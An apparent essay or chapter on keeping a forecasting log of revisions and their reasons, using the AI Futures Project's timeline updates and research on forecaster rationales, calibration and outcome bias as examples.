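| Question | Will the Ledger test's public leaderboard show a score of 80% or more for any AI model, using the standard harness, by 30 June 2027? |
| Old and new probability | 40%, now 50% |
| Evidence and source | A new model scored 68%, according to the leaderboard itself. The previous record was 55%. |
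| Expected beforehand (written 4 January) | The next model will probably score 65 to 70% if the answer is going to be yes, and 58 to 64% if it is going to be no. |
| Likelihoods | A score of 65 to 70% has probability 0.45 if yes and 0.2 if no, a ratio of 2.25. |
| Overlap | A leak on 8 January gave the same score, and I counted it then with a ratio of 1.5. That leaves 2.25/1.5 = 1.5. |
| Cause of change | New evidence only. A colleague is at 65%, but he has seen the same score, so I haven't moved towards him. |
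| What would reverse it | The leaderboard withdraws the score. The leak would then be worthless too, so divide the odds by 2.25. |
| Next review | 15 March 2027, or when the next flagship model appears on the leaderboard |

The old odds of 0.67 multiplied by 1.5 give odds of 1, or 50%.

The date shows what the forecaster could have known and how much of a change the passage of time alone would explain. The question includes the harness because one model can get very different scores in two different harnesses, as GPT-6 Astra did. When a prediction is vague, other people have to work out what it meant. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what probability the company meant, since some of its statements sounded like more than 50% and others didn't.

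Each entry must include what the forecaster expected beforehand, because the same result can call for different revisions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people expect human-level AI to take a long time because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while others think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A surprisingly high score should move the first group much more than the second.

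Recording the source, the likelihoods and the overlap lets the forecaster correct the entry later. If the leaderboard withdraws the score, she can see that she should return to 31%, her forecast before the leak, rather than to 40%. News prompts most entries, so the record also needs a review date to remind her to reconsider the forecast when there is no news. If she reviews the question and keeps her forecast, she should record that too, so that readers know she didn't neglect it.

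### Four causes of change

The entry also gives the cause of the change, which can be new evidence, a changed model, a changed definition or deference to other people. New evidence is something that happened or came to light, and the forecaster should give a likelihood ratio for it. She changes her model when she rethinks what facts she already knew imply for the question, perhaps after finding a mistake. When she changes a definition, she starts answering a different question. Deference means moving her forecast towards somebody else's.

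If a forecaster doesn't record the effects of changed definitions and new evidence separately, the total change can mislead readers. For example, a forecast might rise from 30% to 45% because a looser definition adds 20 points and disappointing results subtract 5. Anyone who saw only the 15-point rise would think the results had been good.

The causes also affect her other forecasts differently. A mistake in her model probably affects every forecast that relies on it, including ones she has no plans to revisit. If a definition changed, she has to restate the old probability under the new definition before she can compare the two. If she deferred to someone else, she has to ask what he knows that she doesn't, because his number may rest on evidence she has already counted. Two people who keep moving their forecasts towards each other's can both become more confident without either learning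 anything.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in enough detail to sort most of the reasons by cause. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. That December, *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) replaced the model behind the scenario's dates. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that could outperform a company's whole programming staff, moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

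The later revisions concern a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

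| Revision | Reason | Cause | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | New evidence | 0.6 years later |
| | Other changes to the model's settings | Changed model | About 0.4 years later |
| | AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | Changed model | About 2 years later |
| | Computing power and staff will grow more slowly | Changed model, perhaps some new evidence | About 1 year later |
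| | Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | Changed model | About 1 year later |
| April 2026 | METR's new task suite | New evidence, mostly about models already counted | Not stated |
| | Time horizons of newly tested models | New evidence | Not stated |
| | Further analysis of existing horizons | Changed model | Not stated |
| | Automated coder needs a shorter time horizon (Kokotajlo) | Changed model, prompted by new evidence | Not stated |
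| | Fast growth in AI companies' revenue | New evidence | Not stated |
| | Researchers at AI companies expect automation soon | Deference | Not stated ("some" evidence) |
| August 2026 | New methods based on coding speed-up and revenue | Changed model | Not stated |
| | Comparison of events with AI 2027 (Kokotajlo) | New evidence | 1 month sooner |
| | Forecasts now assume that nobody slows AI down | Changed definition | Not stated |

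Of the five years added in December, only 0.6 clearly came from new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than events had. They had unknowingly built the old model on the assumption that improvements in AI software don't get harder to find, and a bug in it exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the superhuman coder arrived. Someone who read only the headline might have concluded that AI progress had stalled in 2025, but most of the change came from correcting the forecast.

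These dates also came from the model. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, later than the model's, because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. A log should therefore record a model's output and the forecaster's own probability separately.

The January post set out to correct several newspapers that had confused such figures. Some had compared the year the project considered most likely in April 2025 with the median from December. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Some had also attributed the results of Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's own median for AI that matches top experts had moved from 2028 to December 2030. By the time the scenario was published, its date of 2027 was no longer his median. In the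 interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

The April list omits how far each reason moved the forecast, and some of those amounts would be hard to state. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. If growth is exponential, those doublings take 8.7 months at the old doubling time and 6.3 at the new one, so the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already been applied. A log can deal with this by listing the changes in the order the forecaster made them, with the forecast after each.

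Opus 4.6 also appears more than once in the April list. Its measured horizon went into the trend estimate, and its general impressiveness lowered the requirement. Using both could be legitimate if the model did better on real work than its horizon implied. But if Kokotajlo was impressed by the same long software tasks that METR had measured, he counted them twice. METR's new suite raises a similar question about double counting, because *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 older models, and most of the new figures lay within the old margins of error.

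The project gave only a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, for a sensible reason. If nobody at those companies had thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so the fact that some do think so must count slightly in its favour.

Even the old values need checking. In December Lifland put his median for an automated coder at mid-2032, but the April post gives his earlier median as early 2032. Rounding or a later correction might explain the difference, but the April list doesn't mention a correction.

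### Deference and the choice of settings

One of the methods added in August extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

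Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a date of November 2027, so on this simple version of the method, deferring to them may have made his date as much as six months later. Readers couldn't have learned this from the final date alone. Because Lifland's own forecast appears beside Kokotajlo's, they might also take the partial agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

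Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him basically the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But he already had a forecast when he chose the settings for all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in the August post that they might have been subconsciously biased towards settings that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen those of the simpler uplift model. I would give the agreement only a little weight. It would deserve more if each of them had recorded their settings and reasons before running the model.

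### Grading AI 2027 against events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events were moving compared with the detailed scenario they had published earlier, so that they could stretch or compress the rest of it. In February 2026 they put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. The scenario's rapid advance from coding automation to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At the slower pace it would begin after about 32 months (21/0.65), in late 2027. They adjusted this to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

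The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score rose only to 74.5%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead.

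For time horizons, the grade depended on which prediction they used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. If they had logged the exact prediction and the calculation behind it, they would have found the mismatch between the curve and the model sooner.

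Coding uplift scored badly for yet another reason. The AI Futures Project explained in a comment that it had set the starting level too high because METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, came out after the scenario was published. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, the low grade was attributed mostly to the revised estimate of that level, which made progress look slow, rather than to slower growth.

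By August the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may be real, but Lifland and colleagues had also removed old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Since SWE-bench Verified had been far behind schedule, dropping it would raise the average even if nothing had sped up. The two grades therefore aren't directly comparable, and an entry for the revision should list the change of method as a separate cause.

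### Writing the revision before the evidence

A forecaster can write part of an entry in advance as a conditional forecast, such as "if X happens, I will change my forecast to Y". This leaves her less free to decide afterwards that whatever happened supports her.

Kokotajlo did this in December 2025. He wrote that his forecasts would shorten if benchmark trends kept their pace, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would also count AI revenue as evidence for shorter timelines if it grew fourfold or more in 2026, and for longer ones if it grew twofold or less. By April the horizon trend had continued and revenue was growing quickly, and he shortened his forecasts by more than a year, in line with what he had written. But he hadn't said how far he would move, so readers can't use his list to judge whether the revision was the right size.

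He also mentioned private information that he expected to shorten his forecast within one to three months. If that meant he expected some of his probabilities to rise on average, he should have raised them at once.

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a personal post from October 2023, applies the same idea to a list of developments. For each one, the writer gives the uncertainty, what they expect, and how a surprise should change their mind. They gave a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind would adopt responsible scaling policies, which tie precautions to a model's dangerous abilities, by the end of 2024. If that didn't happen, they would make a "medium update" towards worry. They gave a 65% chance that AI would be used for significant interference in the 2024 US election, but planned to change their view of AI itself very little either way, because the capabilities and the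 willing actors already existed.

Words such as "medium" make it hard to see that the expected rise and expected fall in a forecast must balance. Suppose a "medium" update meant becoming 7 points more worried (an invented figure), and the chance of that was 30%. The writer should then have planned to become 3 points less worried if both companies did adopt policies, since 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3.

The writer was wary of the exercise because events can matter in ways nobody foresaw, and a written plan might then make it harder to respond properly. The forecaster should therefore treat the plan as a default and log her reasons if she departs from it.

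Expectations recorded with a date can also become outdated quickly. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year, including a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Because she had written the forecasts down, she could see this ten months before the deadline.

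### Choosing which evidence to watch for

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding events that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. The interviewee then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date and would greatly change that probability, chose the best one, and gave a new probability assuming it had happened. Repeating this for later dates produced a tree in which each event builds on the ones before it.

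McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 forecast questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their views. The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative about extinction than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

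The popular questions were easy to beat because nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. There were also few superforecasters, and they made many of their judgements in under a minute. Their stated revisions are predictions of how they would change their own forecasts, which the researchers hope to check when questions begin to resolve in 2030. The answer to the most informative question, about an AI disaster with large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response by 2050, would remove only 6% of the average superforecaster's uncertainty. Metaculus has posted four of the best questions so that anyone can give conditional forecasts on them.

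A forecaster can rank possible evidence for her own questions in the same way. For each event she writes down its chance and the forecast she would hold if it happened. Conservation of expected evidence then fixes the forecast she must hold if it doesn't:

forecast if not = (current forecast − chance × forecast if it happens) ÷ (1 − chance)

She squares the two possible changes, averages them using their chances, and divides by p(1 − p), where p is her current forecast. The result is the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. For the Ledger question, now at 50%, some invented events give:

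| Possible event by 15 March | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next flagship model scores at least 74% | 30% | 80% | 37% | 15% |
| Every leading developer pauses training | 2% | 5% | 51% | 1.7% |
| The leaderboard withdraws the 68% score | 5% | 31% | 51% | 0.8% |
| A developer announces more spending on accounting AI | 90% | 51% | 41% | 0.4% |

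A pause would change her forecast more than any other event in the table, but it is so unlikely that she shouldn't spend much time watching for it. The spending announcement is almost certain and would barely change her forecast. She should plan her next review around the flagship model, and write down now that she will change her forecast to 80% if the model scores 74% or more.

McCaslin and colleagues measure each change with logarithms instead of squares. If a forecast moves from p to q, its contribution is

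q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

They average the contributions of the two possible answers and divide by the most that anyone starting from p could expect to learn. This gives 12% for the flagship model in the table and leaves the order unchanged. The logarithmic version gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, which suits questions about extinction, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters.

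Both versions need the chance of the event as well as the size of the revision. The interviewers asked the experts only for the revision, and McCaslin and colleagues later wrote that they should have asked for the chance too. They also propose a related measure for two people who disagree, which ranks questions by how much closer the answer should bring their forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland could use it to choose what to watch for, since evidence that moved both their medians a year in the same direction would leave them just as far apart.

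## Does recording reasons help to judge the reasoning?

Written reasons help a reviewer spot careless forecasts long before enough questions have resolved to judge a forecaster by results. They are much less useful for finding the best forecasters.

Judging by results is slow because luck hides small differences in skill. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. One forecaster says 70% for each of them and another says 80%. When an event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 1) is better by 0.05. When it doesn't, her score is worse by 0.15. On average she loses by

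0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01

On a single question the difference has a standard deviation of 0.092. The two would have to answer (2 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 340, independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even then, they would observe a gap that large only about half the time. Over five questions the worse forecaster is more likely to be ahead (53%), because she wins whenever four or five of the events happen. After 30 questions she is still ahead 28% of the time. Larger mistakes take fewer questions to detect, about 84 for someone who says 90% and loses by 0.04 on average.

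The problem is worse for AI questions that depend on the same trend. If the average correlation between their outcomes is just 0.02, they can't be more informative than 50 independent questions, however many there are.

Good calibration doesn't prove expertise either. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) start from a theorem that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever happens, with a procedure that requires no knowledge of the subject. They recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead, and show how to remove the part of it that comes from poor calibration. Whenever a forecaster would say 80%, she instead gives the share of her earlier 80% forecasts that came true. The overconfident forecaster above would eventually say 70%, which would remove the 0.01 that overconfidence added to her Brier score.

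This correction needs a record of her numbers but not her reasons, so it can't show whether she says 80% because she trusts press releases, counts the same news twice or ignores base rates.

### Remembered forecasts and known outcomes

People can't reliably reconstruct their old forecasts from memory. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to forecast President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For each visit, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the visits, the researchers asked them to recall those probabilities and to say which outcomes they believed had occurred. Two weeks later, 67% of the students remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. After three to six months, 84% did.

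A dated number solves that problem, but someone who knows the outcome may still misjudge the reasons behind the number. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in five experiments with students, described in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another. Students rated the decision higher on a seven-point scale when the man lived, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

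Organisations do this too. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that intelligence agencies have to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, and then take the blame for both false alarms and missed events.

With a log, a reviewer can avoid this bias by grading an entry before the question resolves. If that isn't practical, someone else can remove the outcome from the entry before the reviewer sees it. Grading early also helps with AI questions that won't resolve for years, because the forecaster can correct a bad habit in the meantime.

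### What written reasons reveal about skill

Such a grade is meaningful only if people who forecast well explain their forecasts differently from people who forecast poorly. Several studies have compared forecasters' written explanations, or rationales, with their accuracy.

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to detect whether forecasters used comparison classes (sets of similar past cases that supply a base rate) and whether they weighed conflicting considerations. The software detected the second habit partly by words such as "however". Among 485 paid online forecasters in 2019, the two habits correlated with accuracy at 0.18 and 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In data from the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical tournament described earlier, the correlations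 were 0.32 and 0.28. Both habits predicted accuracy better than the length of the rationale did.

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 best and 500 worst of 2,284 forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open. The best wrote more (69 words and punctuation marks per rationale, against 47), expressed more uncertainty, used more numbers and quoted outside sources more often. They also referred more to the past and less to the present and future. A program given only the text could tell good forecasters from bad about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

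The program was useful even with a single rationale from each person. Of the 100 forecasters it ranked highest on that basis, 64 to 67 were in the better half, depending on the version. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast identified 62, but that score isn't available until the outcome is known.

Language models can look for habits that are harder to detect from individual words. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, listed 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted in advance how each would relate to accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project for each pattern, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. They did the same with older text-analysis software:

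| Measure | Correlation with accuracy of a single forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy over a season |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings, combined | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older software, combined | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Length of the rationale | below 0.01 | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.19 is low, but luck affects any single result so much that no measure could predict it very well. The ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the forecaster's accuracy in the previous year did, but the previous year's accuracy was better at predicting a forecaster's accuracy over a season.

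The strongest sign of a good forecast was a stated probability that matched the written reasons. Forecasters who paid attention to timing also did better. The worst signs were extreme confidence, oversimplification, looking only for supporting evidence, and considering a case's details without comparing it to similar cases.

Low rationale scores were more informative than high ones. Karvetski and colleagues divided the forecasts into nine equal groups by rationale score and compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of recent forecasts on the same question. The lowest group was worse than the median by 0.13 and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. Such scores are therefore of very little help to a reviewer choosing between two good rationales.

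GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of these events from 2011 to 2015. To check, the researchers applied the same scoring to forecasts collected after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46. They also gave GPT-4o the probability with the text, so it could have detected extreme confidence partly from the number. A more serious limitation for a log of changes is that both the 2022 and 2026 studies used only the first rationale each person wrote on a question. Reasons for revising a forecast may be more revealing than those first rationales, or less.

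Signs that distinguish better forecasters from worse ones may also mislead a forecaster who is grading her own entries. Zong and colleagues studied 19 financial analysts who had each made at least 100 forecasts of company earnings, and compared each analyst's accurate forecasts with her inaccurate ones. The accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements, whereas on Good Judgment Open the better forecasters had expressed more uncertainty. Perhaps good forecasters are more cautious in general, but each is right more often when she feels sure. Adding "perhaps" to every entry would make a forecaster's writing look more like a skilled forecaster's without making her forecasts more accurate.

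### Does better writing cause better forecasts?

None of these correlations shows that giving better reasons makes a forecast more accurate. Intelligence or effort could improve both. The Good Judgment Project provides some evidence on this because it randomly assigned people to training, to teams, and to a condition in which judges assessed them on their reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues' 2022 paper estimated what each of these added:

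| Condition | Extra words per rationale | Gain in accuracy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Working in a team | 9 | 0.18 |
| Training | 16 | 0.09 |
| Judged on reasoning | 21 | 0.04 |

All three conditions increased the use of comparison classes by about the same amount, but their effects on accuracy differed greatly. Accuracy improved least in the condition that led people to write the most. This suggests that much of the benefit of teams and training came from something other than what people wrote, though the analysis included only people who wrote at least ten rationales.

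*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested more directly how being judged on reasoning affects forecasters. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 geopolitical questions after the same 90 minutes of training. The researchers told one group they would be judged only on accuracy, a second only on the quality of their reasoning, and a third on both equally.

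Half of the reasoning score came from ratings by other forecasters, about 11 per rationale, who judged how useful the rationale was and how well it applied the training. The other half was based on four activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years: updating often, including links, clicking on news stories and writing comments. Participants didn't know exactly which activities counted.

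Chang and colleagues then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on the scale from 0 to 2:

| What counted | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |

The gap between the groups grew over time. Another group, which received no feedback, scored 0.41, but the researchers hadn't trained its members or assigned them at random. People judged on their reasoning did write explanations that were more helpful to others, whose own forecasts improved after reading them. Chang and colleagues tried only one way of scoring reasoning, and a better one might have done less harm.

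An organisation that keeps logs should therefore score the forecasts as well as review the reasons. If it rewards only good entries, it will probably get useful explanations but less accurate forecasts. Accountability also may not improve forecasts of AI policy, which can be both very random and politically charged. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation, found that accountability generally didn't improve judgements on tasks with either feature, and sometimes made them worse.

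Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that psychological tests taken in advance were useful predictors of accuracy at first, but that past accuracy predicted better as more results came in. Written reasons are probably also most useful early, while a forecaster has little track record. Someone who has just begun to forecast AI progress may have to wait years for enough results, so her reasons could matter for a long time.

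### Scoring a single entry

When a question resolves, the forecaster can score every entry she made on it, which links each reason to a result. Under the logarithmic score, the gain from an entry when the event happens is

log(new probability ÷ old probability)

If the event doesn't happen, she uses the probabilities that it wouldn't. In this continuation of the invented bill, the committee's announcement takes her from 20% to 43% as before, and two more pieces of news follow:

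| Entry | Change | Gain if the bill passes | Gain if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee announces a vote | 20% to 43% | 0.77 | −0.34 |
| A large company opposes the bill | 43% to 35% | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| First chamber passes the bill | 35% to 70% | 0.69 | −0.77 |
| All three | 20% to 70% | 1.25 | −0.98 |

The table uses natural logarithms, and dividing the gains by 0.69 converts them to the base-2 units used earlier. The gains always add up to the difference between the first and last forecasts' scores, so no credit is lost or counted twice. The sum has to exclude any entry that records a changed definition.

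If the bill passes, the entry about the company has a negative score. That doesn't make it a mistake, since opposition from a large company may well make a bill less likely to pass, and some bills pass anyway. The announcement is an even clearer case. Moving to 43% was exactly right by Bayes' rule, but a bill with a 43% chance fails 57% of the time, so this correct update is more likely to lose points than to gain them. It is worth making because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss:

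0.43 × 0.77 − 0.57 × 0.34 = 0.14

She can calculate this expected gain for every entry from her own two probabilities. Comparing it with the actual gain over many entries shows whether she overreacts or underreacts to each type of evidence. On average, her actual gains will be smaller than expected if she overreacts and larger if she underreacts. For example, moving to 43% would have gained her only 0.03 on average if the right forecast after the announcement had been 33%, and 0.27 if it had been 55%.

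The next step is to add up the gains by type of evidence. These totals are invented:

| Type of evidence | Entries | Actual gain | Expected gain | Typical luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models | 20 | 1.9 | 2.0 | ±2.0 |
| Studies and benchmarks | 15 | −0.6 | 1.2 | ±1.5 |
| Laws, vetoes and delays | 12 | 1.8 | 0.9 | ±1.3 |

She seems to handle new models well, overreact to studies and underreact to policy news, but the evidence for this is weak. The last column gives the standard deviation of each total if her probabilities were all correct. This is roughly the square root of twice the expected gain when the changes are moderate and the entries concern unrelated questions. Her total for studies is 1.8 below what she expected, only slightly more than one standard deviation. If the pattern continued, the shortfall would reach two standard deviations at about 45 entries on studies.

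She can still use a weak pattern to decide what to examine. The score might prompt her to reread the 15 entries on studies and find that in nine of them she never asked whether the study measured what it claimed to. She couldn't have learned that from the score alone.

She can also run a quicker check that doesn't need outcomes. By conservation of expected evidence, her forecast should on average stay where a revision leaves it. If she raises her forecast by an average of 10 points after a benchmark result, and has usually lowered it again by four points by the next review, then by her own later judgement she is overreacting. This check can give her an answer within months, but it won't detect an error she still believes at the next review.

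### When the stated reason isn't the real one

All of this assumes that the reasons in the log are the ones that changed the forecast, but people are often wrong about why they reached a judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason.

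Forecasters' accounts of their own methods have a similar weakness. In the final year of the Good Judgment Project, some participants ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues reported in 2022 that the ticks correlated only 0.29 with what the software found in the rationales, and that the ticks predicted accuracy less well than the software did (0.15 against 0.33). Some of the disagreement came from the software, whose ratings correlated only 0.52 with those of human readers, but that can't explain why the software predicted accuracy better.

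The forecaster can't remove this problem, but she can make invented reasons easier to spot. Writing down her expectations before the news arrives also helps here. She can also show a colleague the entry without the new probability and ask what forecast the reasons imply. If the colleague says 50% and she wrote 70%, something that isn't in the log influenced her forecast. This tests whether the text matches the number, and that match was the strongest good sign in the 2026 study. An invented reason doesn't invalidate the entry's score, which depends only on the probabilities and the outcome.

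In the subset of rationales that human readers had rated, Karvetski and colleagues found that longer ones tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62), though length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of a single forecast. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with that accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language model's ratings. In the newer data, however, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the model's did.

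A reviewer can guard against this by checking specific points, such as whether the entry gives a base rate and whether the forecast fits the reasons, instead of grading the overall impression. A language model can do the first screening cheaply, since scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400. But the forecasters in that tournament weren't writing for a language model. Once forecasters know what earns a high score, they can include the right phrases without doing the thinking, and the scores will be a worse measure of their reasoning.

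### When explaining hardens a view

Writing down why something is true can make people believe it more firmly. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross tested this in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). They gave people case histories suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, or worse ones, and later revealed that the cases were invented. Many people still believed in the connection, and a second experiment indicated that this was partly because they had worked out an explanation for it. A forecaster who has written a persuasive entry about a benchmark score may similarly fail to reverse her revision fully after the score is withdrawn.

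It matters which reasons people write down. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer two-choice questions and state how sure they were. People who first listed reasons for and against each answer gave much more realistic probabilities. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or both. Writing a contradicting reason helped, but writing a supporting one didn't. So the forecaster should write down the best reason against her revision before she settles on a number. A complete entry already includes an instruction for undoing the update, which protects her further because she can follow it without feeling persuaded.

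An audience can also distort a forecaster's reasons. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, wrote that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to the views of those they answer to. If a forecaster knows that her manager expects AI soon, she may fill her log with reasons for expecting it soon. She will be freer to disagree if the reviewer doesn't reveal his forecast until she has recorded hers.

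### How much time a log is worth

Working out careful reasons takes hours per question, which makes it difficult to do for the many questions needed to judge forecasters by their results. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that spending more than ten hours on a question is hard to sustain across the 30 or more questions in nearly every tournament. Tournaments need that many to identify the best forecasters. At ten hours each, the 340 questions from the start of this section would take 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

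Most entries can be much shorter. The median rationale in the 2026 study was 35 words long, and even texts that short contained enough to identify many of the weakest forecasts. The forecaster can save the full entry for large changes. Suppose that in a year she makes four changes of 20 points and 60 changes of 2 points. Measured by squared changes, the four large ones account for 87% of her movement, so four careful entries would explain most of it. For each small change she can record the date, the two probabilities and the type of evidence, which is enough to include it in the totals. She shouldn't leave out the small changes, because 60 slight overreactions could add up to a large error.
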